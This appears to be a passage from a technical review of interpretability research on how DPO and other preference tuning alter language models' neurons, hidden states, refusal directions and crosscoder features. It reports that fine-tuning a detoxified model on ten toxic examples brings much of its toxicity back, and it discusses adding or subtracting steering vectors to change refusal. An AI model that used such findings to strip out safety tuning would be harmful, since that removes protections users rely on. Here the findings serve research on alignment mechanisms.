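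A stricter definition counted a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o classified at least one of the ten tokens it promoted most as offensive. Only 59 neurons met this definition in GPT-2 medium, and between 3 and 14 in each of the newer models. Patching these neurons, which are the easiest for a person to interpret, reproduced only about 20% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and less than 2% in the others.

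This result is a good reason to ask for a quantitative causal test of any mechanistic explanation, even one that seems as complete as this one did. Each step of the original account had evidence, and the first paper included interventions, but none of those interventions measured what share of DPO's effect passed through the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues also happened to study the model with the highest share, and someone who had started with Gemma might never have proposed the toxic neurons as the explanation.

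After the correction, the evidence for the offset holds up better than the claim that it silences the neurons. Like the earlier paper, Yang and colleagues found that value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 and that small changes accumulated across the network, but they disagree with it about how the accumulated change affects the text.

### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every MLP neuron. A neuron's contribution to toxicity, as measured by the probe, is its activation times the component of its value vector along the probe direction. DPO can lower this product in four ways, depending on the signs of the two factors. The table gives an invented example of each, using components of +0.5 or −0.5.

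| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Change in contribution to toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned (+0.5) | Positive | 0.40 to 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.18 |
| Toxic-aligned (+0.5) | Negative | −0.10 to −0.14 | −0.05 to −0.07 |
| Anti-toxic (−0.5) | Positive | 0.40 to 0.44 | −0.20 to −0.22 |
| Anti-toxic (−0.5) | Negative | −0.10 to −0.06 | 0.05 to 0.03 |

In each row the contribution falls by 0.02. The last row, the least intuitive, involves anti-toxic value vectors, which point away from toxicity. When Yang and colleagues multiplied some of these vectors by −1 and applied the logit lens, they got swear words. A negative activation also reverses the vector inside the model, so a neuron of this kind slightly promotes toxic words while it is inactive. DPO weakens this effect by bringing the activation closer to zero.

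The original account considered only neurons in the first row. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size. In GPT-2 medium, 90% of the neurons that reduced toxicity had negative activations, which isn't surprising because 87% of all neurons in that model have them.

Yang and colleagues patched the groups one at a time, keeping the earlier patches in place. The first five rows below follow the order of the experiment.

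| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Anti-toxic, negative, added | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative, added | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO model | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
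| Share of DPO's effect from all four | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Dampening active toxic neurons explains little of the reduction in toxicity in Llama and Mistral, even when all of these neurons are included. In Llama, patching all of the roughly 60,000 toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations lowered toxicity to 0.488, the same level reached by patching only 256 neurons. In Mistral, patching about 70,000 had less effect than patching 256. These results are stronger evidence against the original account than the 256-neuron test alone, because they address the objection that 256 neurons were too few.

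Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama (0.278 against DPO's 0.241) and Gemma (0.260 against 0.245). Another table in the paper gives a different DPO score for Mistral, 0.221, but the patched score is lower than both. Patching also lowered F1, from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 medium, from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama and from 0.231 to 0.213 in Gemma, while DPO left it within 0.004 of the original in all three. One possible reason for the drop is that the patch used activations averaged over all the prompts instead of the DPO model's activations on each prompt.

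### Why patching could do better than DPO

Yang and colleagues' partial copy of DPO's changes outperforms DPO because the four groups include only neurons that DPO made contribute less to toxicity. DPO had this effect on between 52% and 58% of the neurons and made the rest contribute more. Copying only the harmful changes raised toxicity in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium, although that model's ability to predict ordinary text also collapsed.

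This selection makes the positive result harder to interpret than the negative one. If DPO had changed every activation at random, about half of the changes would still have lowered toxicity along the probe direction. Those changes would still have fallen into the four groups, because two signs have only four combinations, and patching only that half would also have lowered toxicity. The existence of the groups and the direction in which each group's activations moved therefore follow from the definition and are not discoveries about DPO.

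Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001 to 0.004 between how a neuron's activation shifted and how toxic its value vector was. They describe the shifts as largely random. A bias this small can add up over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and presumably it did, since toxicity fell. But the patching experiment amplifies the bias by leaving out the shifts that worked against it.

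They also built a version of the intervention that uses no information from DPO. They chose about half of the neurons by their alignment with the probe and changed each activation by 1%, up or down, whichever lowered toxicity. This reduced toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as with DPO or lower, though F1 fell again. They present this as a validation of their understanding of DPO. The result shows that enough very small changes with the right signs are sufficient to make a model much less toxic, which makes a distributed mechanism plausible. But if almost any such set of changes works, the result doesn't show that DPO works in the same way.

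A fairer test would patch all MLP neurons at once, including the harmful half, and compare the result with DPO. If the patched model matched the DPO model, the neurons' changed activations would account for the effect. Any gap would have to come from elsewhere, such as the attention layers or the slightly altered value vectors. A control with random shifts, filtered the same way as the real ones, would show how much of the four-group result comes from the filter.

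The groups also depend on treating toxicity as one direction. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues tried three directions, which corresponded roughly to swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the value vectors were then toxic-aligned on one direction and anti-toxic on another, so the researchers could no longer sort the neurons into coherent groups and went back to the single probe. This was reasonable for the patching experiments, but "toxic-aligned" therefore describes a neuron's relation to one classifier, and a neuron that reduces swearing may increase another kind of toxic language.

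The negative finding remains solid. When Yang and colleagues copied the actual changes DPO had made to the most toxic neurons, most of the reduction in toxic text was absent. This test doesn't select favourable changes, and it gave the same result in four models.

### Experiments on other models and other behaviours

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) reran DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Gemma 2B. On a sample prompt in GPT-2 small, the changes in the hidden states were small and spread over many layers and tokens, which agrees with both earlier studies. They also plotted how much each neuron's activation changed against its alignment with toxicity and got a U-shaped curve, with the most toxic-aligned and most anti-toxic neurons changing most and neutral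 ones changing least.

This U-shaped curve and the near-zero correlation can both hold, because a U-shape has no overall slope and the curve shows only the size of the changes, not whether activations rose or fell. The strongly aligned neurons may have moved further but not reliably in the helpful direction, or there may have been too few of them to affect a correlation over the whole model. In either case, DPO does affect toxic neurons more than most others, as the original account claimed, but this doesn't explain the drop in toxic text.

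The same experiments give some idea of what the rejected texts contribute. Before training, GPT-2 small's toxicity on prompts from the training set was 0.282. Training only on the preferred continuations, without comparing them to the rejected ones, reduced it to 0.237 and made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2 had generated the preferred continuations itself, so the model had little to learn from them. DPO, which does compare the two, reduced toxicity to 0.151.

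Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tested whether the toxicity would come back. They fine-tuned the DPO version of GPT-2 medium on ten toxic examples, and its score on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 0.224 to 0.357, almost halfway back to the original 0.513. Gemma 2B's score went a quarter of the way back. This is behavioural evidence that DPO leaves the capability in place, and collecting it did not require examining any neurons. Lee and colleagues had asked whether a training method could eliminate the toxic regions instead of steering around them. The new method in the 2026 paper is meant to do this by training the model until a classifier can no longer tell toxic from harmless continuations by their internal states. It changed the toxic neurons far more than DPO did. After fine-tuning on the same ten examples, GPT-2 medium's score still rose, but by less, from 0.206 to 0.294.

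The four groups contain more than half of all MLP neurons, which is only a loose upper limit on how many are needed to reproduce DPO's effect. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives a lower figure for a related behaviour, the avoidance of harmful answers. It compared SFT models with their DPO versions and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed, regardless of what they seemed to represent. Patching the top 20,000 neurons into the SFT models recovered over 90% of DPO's safety improvement. That was 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A control experiment patched randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer, to rule out the possibility that any 20,000 would work.

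These results concern a different behaviour and different training data, so they don't overturn the finding that DPO's effect on toxicity is widely distributed. They do suggest that "distributed" can mean a few per cent of the neurons instead of nearly all of them. They also suggest that it is better to choose which neurons to patch by how much they changed than by their similarity to a probe, because selecting by similarity assumes in advance what the relevant neurons represent.

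*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes the opposite claim, that preference tuning acts through a few middle layers. Chaudhury patched the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time, on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found that the middle layers had the largest effect. This comparison covers all of the Instruct model's post-training, not just preference tuning, and Chaudhury notes that he tested only one pair of models. Small changes to every layer might also produce a peak in the middle. The residual stream at layer 8 contains everything that layers 1 to 8 have added to it, so patching it would transfer all the changes accumulated up to that point and still leave later layers to act on them.

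Toxicity may not be in the same place in every model. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared how five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters respond to toxic and neutral prompts. The differences were strongest in the early layers of Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama, but in the late layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The study didn't compare models before and after tuning, and a model may respond differently to a toxic prompt simply because it contains different words. Editing the MLP layers lowered the rate of unsafe output by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, while editing the attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6. Attention evidently has some influence on toxicity, which is a reason to look beyond MLP neurons, but the patching of the four groups left it out.

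### Why the changes are small and spread out

Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty, which DPO inherits from the RLHF objective, discourages any weight from moving far, so training has to make many small changes instead of a few large ones. Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation.

They contrast this with a finding by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who studied ordinary fine-tuning, with no preferences or KL penalty, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, particularly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. If the model had seldom counted *b* before fine-tuning, it did well only on strings with this pattern. It had apparently kept counting *a* and learned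 to add one.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, and they could often trace it to particular components in the later half of the model. When they fine-tuned with a small learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*'s. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations, even though the model no longer reported it.

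They found similar persistence in small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, the share of stories with twists rose from 12% to 56% in one model. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. Both lines of work found that fine-tuning mostly doesn't remove capabilities, but they differ on whether the change that hides them is concentrated in a few late neurons or spread across the network.

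The KL penalty might explain that difference, but it constrains only the model's outputs, and neither paper shows how a limit on outputs would limit changes to the weights. A large change to a few weights would incur no penalty if it altered the outputs only on toxic prompts, and a small change to every weight could incur a large one if the effects added up on ordinary text. A small learning rate and an early end to training would more simply explain why the weights barely moved. They don't explain why the change was distributed, however, because Jain and colleagues found the clearest wrappers at their smallest learning rate.

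The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues called the change distributed because the weights had shifted a little everywhere. Jain and colleagues called it localised because removing a few neurons was enough to undo it. Both can be true of one model. Nearly every step of gradient descent changes nearly every weight, so Jain and colleagues' models probably also had small shifts throughout. A small edit was enough to bring back the toxicity in GPT-2, so the change in that model might count as localised by Jain and colleagues' standard.

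A fairly small experiment could test the conjecture that the KL penalty spreads the change across more neurons. Yang and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty to their DPO training, with a weight between 0.02 and 0.1 chosen for each model to preserve its fluency. Researchers could train one of these models on the same pairs at several weights, including zero, and stop each run when toxicity reached the same level. They could then rank the neurons by how much they changed and patch them in that order to find how many it takes to reproduce 90% of the effect. If the conjecture is right, that number should rise with the weight. Neither paper reports such a comparison, so the role of the KL penalty remains untested, as the role of the toxic neurons was before Yang and colleagues patched them.

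## Whether preference training amounts to a shift in one direction

In GPT-2 medium, many small changes added up to an offset that was fairly consistent from prompt to prompt. If preference training worked this way in general, researchers could describe a tuned model as the original model plus one fixed vector, and undo the tuning by subtracting that vector. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim in *D-STEER* that DPO does work this way, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that DPO moved one model's last hidden state by nearly the same vector on most prompts.

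### The gap between two candidate tokens

The argument for a fixed vector starts from the last step of a transformer. Write $h$ for the final hidden state, from which the model computes its next-token scores, and $e_a$ for the output embedding of token $a$, a fixed vector. The logit of $a$ is the dot product $h \cdot e_a$, so after the prompt $x$

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) = h \cdot e_a - \log \sum_j e^{\,h \cdot e_j}.$$

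The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every candidate token. It therefore cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) - \log \pi(b \mid x) = h \cdot (e_a - e_b).$$

Suppose $h = (2, 1)$, and the embeddings are $(1, 0)$ for "Sorry" and $(0, 1)$ for "Sure". The gap between their logits is 1, so "Sorry" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Sure", regardless of the other tokens' logits. If the preferred answer starts with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure", gradient descent on the DPO loss pushes $h$ along $(1, -1)$. A move to $(2.5, 0.5)$ raises the gap to 2, which makes "Sorry" about 7.4 times as likely as "Sure".

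This identity holds for every language model that ends in a softmax, tuned or not, and it gives one direction for each pair of tokens. When the request is harmless, annotators may prefer the answer that starts with "Sure", which gives the opposite direction, $(-1, 1)$. A pair of answers that differ in "Paris" and "Lyon" gives another direction, perhaps unrelated to both. All these pairs train the same weights, but algebra alone can't determine whether their effects merge into one common shift or the network learns different shifts for different kinds of prompt.

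Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, make the same objection and add that, for whole answers, the identity is exact only at the position where the two answers first differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so its hidden states differ and the two sums no longer cancel. If two 200-token answers differ at the first token, the identity is exact at only one of the 200 positions.

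### The average shift in Llama-2-7B

Raina and colleagues ran DPO on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, using preference pairs from two public datasets of assistant conversations and keeping the token embeddings fixed. They compared the model immediately before and after training, which isolates the effect of DPO. For each held-out prompt, they recorded the final-layer hidden state in both models, then averaged the differences across prompts to get the average shift, $v^*$.

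The shifts for individual prompts were nearly parallel to it, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. The researchers also computed the singular values of the shifts, which measure how far the shifts extend along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so one direction dominated. The same was true in the upper layers, from about layer 22 of 32.

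A cosine of 0.94 with the average shift leaves a remainder about a third as long as the whole shift. In principle, this remainder could contain everything that matters. For example, suppose DPO moves every state by 10 units along a shared direction, and by 4 units along a second direction, towards refusal on harmful prompts and away from it on harmless ones. With equal numbers of both, the second component cancels out in the average, but each prompt's shift still has a cosine of 0.93 with that average. The measured singular values rule out this case, because the second would be 0.4 times the first, but they are consistent with a remainder spread thinly over more than a dozen directions.

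The length of a shift is also a poor measure of its effect. A vector that raised every token's logit by the same amount would leave all the probabilities unchanged, however long it was. To test whether $v^*$ affects behaviour, Raina and colleagues subtracted increasing multiples of it from the tuned model's hidden states. The tuned model's agreement with the preferred answers fell steadily, as did another language model's ratings of its answers. Subtracting the whole vector made the model behave almost as it had before DPO.

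They present this result only as curves, so we can't calculate what share of DPO's effect $v^*$ accounts for, as Yang and colleagues did for the toxic neurons. The result also follows largely from the cosines. If every shift is close to $v^*$, subtracting $v^*$ returns each hidden state to roughly where it was before DPO, and only the conversion to probabilities remains after the final layer. Beyond what the cosines imply, the experiment shows that the thinly spread remainder of the shifts made little difference to these scores.

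The opposite experiment added a different vector to the untuned model, the difference between the embeddings of a preferred and a rejected token. Moderate amounts improved the ratings and reduced toxicity, while larger amounts made the answers drift from the prompt. But by the identity above, adding this vector widens the gap between those two tokens in any model, so the improvement doesn't show that DPO had made the same change. The paper uses the same symbol for the embedding difference and the average shift, and doesn't report how closely they align. A more direct test would add $v^*$ itself to the untuned model and measure how much of the tuned behaviour appeared.

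Another experiment in the paper has a similar problem. It computed the gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the gradients pointed in essentially the same direction. For a fixed pair of tokens, this follows from the algebra, so the result can't show that different prompts share a direction.

The training setup may also favour a simple shift. Raina and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, ten times the value in the worked example of the DPO loss, and a higher $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. A small change is more likely than a large one to look like a single vector, so the cosines might be lower if training moved the model further.

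Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing what it believes. The steering experiments measure behaviour, and the cosine similarities describe the geometry of the change. Neither shows what the model represents as true or right, so the evidence for a common shift is much stronger than the evidence for this interpretation.

### Patching one layer at a time

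A shift at the last layer might originate much earlier. When Chaudhury patched Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was largest near the middle layers. He also tested how many directions were needed for that effect, which bears on the one-vector claim.

Chaudhury rebuilt the tuned activations at layer 9 from only their four largest components and patched them into the base model. The log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected answer rose by 161.6 on average, compared with 160.3 when the complete activations were patched in. He concludes that the effect of preference tuning is low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of it.

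However, these four components describe the tuned model's activations, not the difference between the tuned model and the base model. The activations also contain what the model has computed about the input text. It is also unclear how much of the variation the components preserve, since the figure is about 15% in the paper's main text and 0.986 in a table. The result is much more interesting if the first figure is right, because if the second is right, Chaudhury patched in an almost complete copy of the activations and a similar effect would be expected.

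The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. A rise of 160, summed over a whole answer, makes the preferred answer about $10^{70}$ times more likely relative to the rejected one. Without the difference between the two unpatched models, we cannot tell what fraction of the tuning's effect the patch reproduces, or whether it does something tuning doesn't.

To find further evidence that the effect is localised, Chaudhury used LASSO to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each of the 16 layers. LASSO is a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, of −0.18. The negative sign is odd given the proposed explanation, because it means the gain was smaller on pairs where the models differed more at that layer. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the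 others, and distances at neighbouring layers are probably closely related. The result is therefore weak evidence that only one layer matters.

Patching in the other direction, from the base model into the tuned one, had little effect. So the tuned model's middle-layer state may be enough to produce the preferred behaviour in the base model, but it doesn't seem necessary for that behaviour in the tuned model. The tuned model's later layers might restore the preference after the patch. The paper labels the tuned model "DPO" in one figure but describes it elsewhere as supervised fine-tuned, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of preference training.

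### Refusal before and after post-training

Refusal is a better-studied case. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This direction is strongly active on prompts the model would refuse and weakly active on harmless ones. A behaviour can therefore depend on a single direction even if post-training did not add the same vector to the activations on every prompt.

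They also tested whether post-training creates the refusal direction. When they ran base models on harmful and harmless prompts, the activations aligned with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction much as they did in the chat model. They suggest that safety training connects refusal to an existing representation, much as post-training did for true and false statements in Laubrock's study. But this alignment alone doesn't show that a base model uses the direction to refuse, since the direction may only encode that a request is harmful.

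*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) seems to contradict this. It compares refusal directions extracted separately from the base, SFT and final versions of several models, and finds that post-training changed the direction and that the base model's direction had only limited influence on refusal in the post-trained models.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that in a base model, harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 units along one axis and 4 along another, so the base model's own direction is $(3, 4)$. Suppose also that the chat model's refusal depends only on the first axis, $(1, 0)$. The two directions are clearly different, with a cosine of 0.6, but the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts are still 3 units apart along the chat model's direction. Post-training may reuse part of what distinguishes harmful prompts in the base model and ignore the rest.

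*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared the refusal directions produced by three training methods. It trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include written reasoning before the answer, and ORPO, which learns from preference pairs without a reference model. In all three models, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were much closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. The content of the example answers apparently mattered more than whether the method compared a preferred answer with a rejected one.

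This doesn't show that preference training in general leaves the direction unchanged. The ORPO loss includes the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answers, so some similarity to SFT is to be expected, whereas the DPO loss has no such term. The training data also differed, because ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt. To get the preference pairs, the researchers matched 4,000 safety prompts with the original dataset and had 11,179 prompts for ORPO in the end.

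Training methods that produced similar directions didn't always produce similar mechanisms. In Llama, patching showed that a few attention heads had the largest effects on refusal after SFT, while after ORPO the effect was spread over many MLP layers. Comparing only the directions would not have revealed this difference. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated after all three kinds of training, so the model's architecture or pretraining evidently matters as well.

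The same study added each model's refusal direction to its activations to make it refuse more. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed about the same in Gemma, but in the SFT version of Llama it fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at moderate strength and to zero at high strength. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Even when a direction controls a behaviour, adding it to the activations on every prompt can change much more than the training did.

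### Shifts that depend on the prompt

If training changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, its output for an input $z$ shifts by $\Delta W z$, which normally varies with $z$. The shift will still be nearly constant if the inputs are similar to each other, and hidden states often are. Jafari and colleagues compared hidden states from steered answers to different instructions, in prose, code and mathematics, and found them highly similar, even after shuffling their order.

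Another reason to be cautious about the high cosines in Llama-2-7B is that other kinds of fine-tuning might produce them too. Researchers could test this by training the same model on the preferred answers alone, or on unrelated text, and measuring how parallel the shifts are. If they found cosines of 0.94 again, the common direction would reflect how fine-tuning affects this model in general, and we would learn little from it about preferences.

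Jafari and colleagues also provide more direct evidence against a universal fixed vector. They used the DPO loss to train small adapters for instruction-tuned models. The adapters alter the attention layers, so the shift they cause can depend on the surrounding text. Each training example had an instruction, an answer that expressed a particular concept and an answer that didn't, and the examples covered many concepts.

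For 150 concepts, one study compared the average shift caused by adapters with a steering vector for the same concept. The vector came from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences between activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour. Across six models, the shift and the vector agreed best for concepts that change the whole output, such as its language or format. They agreed less for concepts such as how to frame an argument or develop a discussion, where the right change depends on what the text has already covered.

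Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement with the CAA vector doesn't rule out a shift in some other fixed direction. Their measure also averages each adapter's shifts over prompts, so an adapter that made the same shift on every prompt would score low if that shift differed from the CAA vector, while one whose shifts varied widely could score high if their average matched it. The result therefore shows that preference-trained changes differ from a standard steering vector for some concepts, but the measure doesn't show how much those changes vary from prompt to prompt. Computing Raina and colleagues' per-prompt cosines separately for each concept would measure that variation.

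Both approaches also appear in methods that replace preference training with steering. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a steering vector on preference pairs, and *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) selects one from the activations that preferred and rejected answers produce. *DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, instead uses the prompt to choose which sparse autoencoder features to change, and reports better scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, for Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models. The success of these methods does not show whether DPO makes the same internal change.

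### What one fixed vector could explain

Suppose DPO added the same vector $v$ to every final hidden state, just before the conversion to logits. By the identity, the log-probability gap between tokens $a$ and $b$ would change by $v \cdot (e_a - e_b)$, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Preference training would then amount to a fixed bonus or penalty for each token in the vocabulary.

Such a simple change could still produce selective behaviour. Suppose that before tuning, the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure" is −1 on a request for help with a weapon and −6 on a request for a cake recipe. If the model can choose only between these two tokens, it starts with "Sorry" 27% of the time on the first request and 0.2% on the second. Adding 3 to both gaps raises these figures to 88% and 5%. The tuned model refuses mostly where it should, even though tuning shifted both gaps equally,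 because the base model already distinguished the two requests. This would fit the finding that base models already represent the refusal direction.

However, adding a fixed vector cannot change which of two prompts the model is more likely to refuse. Suppose the gap is −2 for a harmless question about how to kill a Python process and −4 for a cleverly worded request for help with fraud. To make the model refuse the fraud request half the time, the vector has to add 4 to both gaps, and the model then refuses the Python question 88% of the time. If preference training teaches a model to refuse the fraud request and answer the Python question, it must have shifted the two hidden states differently.

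Someone who can see only the models' output probabilities can test the one-vector claim by checking whether preference tuning changes the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities by the same amount on every prompt. At the last layer, interpretability therefore adds little to a careful comparison of probabilities. It can add more in earlier layers, where different computations could produce the same output shift.

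Raina and colleagues also state a weaker version of their claim, in which the direction is fixed but the size of the shift varies with the prompt. This version can account for a change in the order of the two requests if the shift is larger on the fraud request than on the Python question. But the vector doesn't explain how the model sets the size of the shift, which is then most of what needs explaining. For refusal, explaining this would require finding the components that detect a harmful request and the connections through which they activate the refusal direction.

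Even if researchers knew the vector exactly, they couldn't tell from it where the shift came from. The offset in GPT-2 medium, for example, could in principle have come from a large change in a few neurons instead of small changes in many. They also couldn't tell which preference pairs led to the shift, although they can use behaviour vectors to search the training data for likely candidates.

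## Comparing a model's features before and after tuning

The average shift that Raina and colleagues measured summarises how DPO moved a model's activations, but it doesn't identify the concepts involved. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could help to identify them, but if researchers train one SAE on the model before tuning and another on the model after it, they get two separate dictionaries and still have to work out which features match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024), which they asked readers to treat as preliminary work.

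### From paired activations to sorted features

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer and token. This gives pairs of vectors, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{tuned}}$. An encoder takes both vectors of a pair and computes one activation for each feature $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot h^{\text{tuned}} + c_j\big).$$

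Most of these activations are zero on any given token. Two decoders then reconstruct the two vectors from the same list of activations:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

A feature therefore fires equally strongly for both models, but it has a separate direction in each. Training minimises

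$$E^{\text{base}} + E^{\text{tuned}} + \mu \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|\big),$$

where each $E$ measures how badly the crosscoder reconstructs one model's activations, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the code sparse.

If a concept exists only in the tuned model, its base direction does nothing to reduce the error, so the penalty shrinks that direction to zero. Researchers use this to sort the features by the lengths, or norms, of their two directions:

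$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

Equal norms give 0.5. A norm of 1 in the tuned model and 0.05 in the base model gives 0.975. Researchers usually class a feature as base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only above 0.9.

The crosscoder's penalty adds the two norms separately, which makes this sorting sharper. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would penalise the norm of the joined direction, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. If the tuned norm is 1, increasing the base norm from 0 to 0.1 raises that penalty by only 0.005, but it raises the crosscoder's penalty by 0.1. The crosscoder therefore pushes small norms to zero, including some it should have kept.

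### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identify two ways the standard crosscoder can make a concept appear to exist only in the tuned model when the base model has it too.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage." Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the tuned model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, the penalty weight $\mu$ is 0.2, and the error is half the squared distance. Reconstructing the base model's part would lower the error by 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011, but raise the penalty by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Reconstructing only some of it would also raise the penalty more than it lowers the error, so the best base norm is exactly zero. The feature is then classed as tuned-only, and the base model's 0.15 units remain in the reconstruction error.

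In latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns two copies of one shared concept. For example, a shared feature with an activation of 3 and norms of 1 and 1 has a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, before multiplying by $\mu$. A base-only copy with norms of 1 and 0 and a tuned-only copy with norms of 0 and 1, both with an activation of 3, can together produce the same reconstructions. Each copy adds 3 to the penalty, so the total is still 6. The loss is therefore the same, and training does not favor the shared feature.

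The same thing can happen when the two models use a concept on partly different texts. Suppose both models have a direction for dangerous requests. Questions about bombs activate it in both models, insults activate it only in the tuned model, and legal disclaimers activate it only in the base model. An accurate dictionary would have three features, one for each case. The standard crosscoder can reach the same loss with two: a "tuned-only" feature that fires on bombs and insults, and a "base-only" feature that fires on bombs and disclaimers. The "tuned-only" feature is specific to the tuned model only when it fires on insults.

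Minder and colleagues found signs of such splitting in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They found 109 pairs of one tuned-only and one base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts, and in some they almost never fired together. This suggests that tuning can change when a model uses a concept while leaving the concept's direction almost unchanged.

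### A test for false tuned-only features

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take the tuned model's direction for a feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\|^2.$$

They do the same for the tuned model's activations, then divide the result from before tuning by the result from after. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

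Suppose a feature fires with an activation of 1 on 1,000 tokens. The tuned model has the concept at strength 2 on all of them, and the base model has it at the same strength on 900 of them. The multiples are then 2 for the tuned model and 1.8 for the base model, and their ratio is 0.9. The two models share the concept, even if the crosscoder gave the feature a base norm of zero.

Two variants of the test show which artefact occurred. If the concept appears in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, complete shrinkage is the cause. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features are representing it, which suggests latent decoupling.

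Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a method called BatchTopK. During training, it ranks all feature activations in a batch by their size times the sum of the feature's two norms, and keeps the highest-ranked, an average of 100 per input. Without a penalty on the norms, a weak base direction can remain. The method also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the two copies take two of these places. In the example above, both versions still score 6, but the shared feature uses half as many places.

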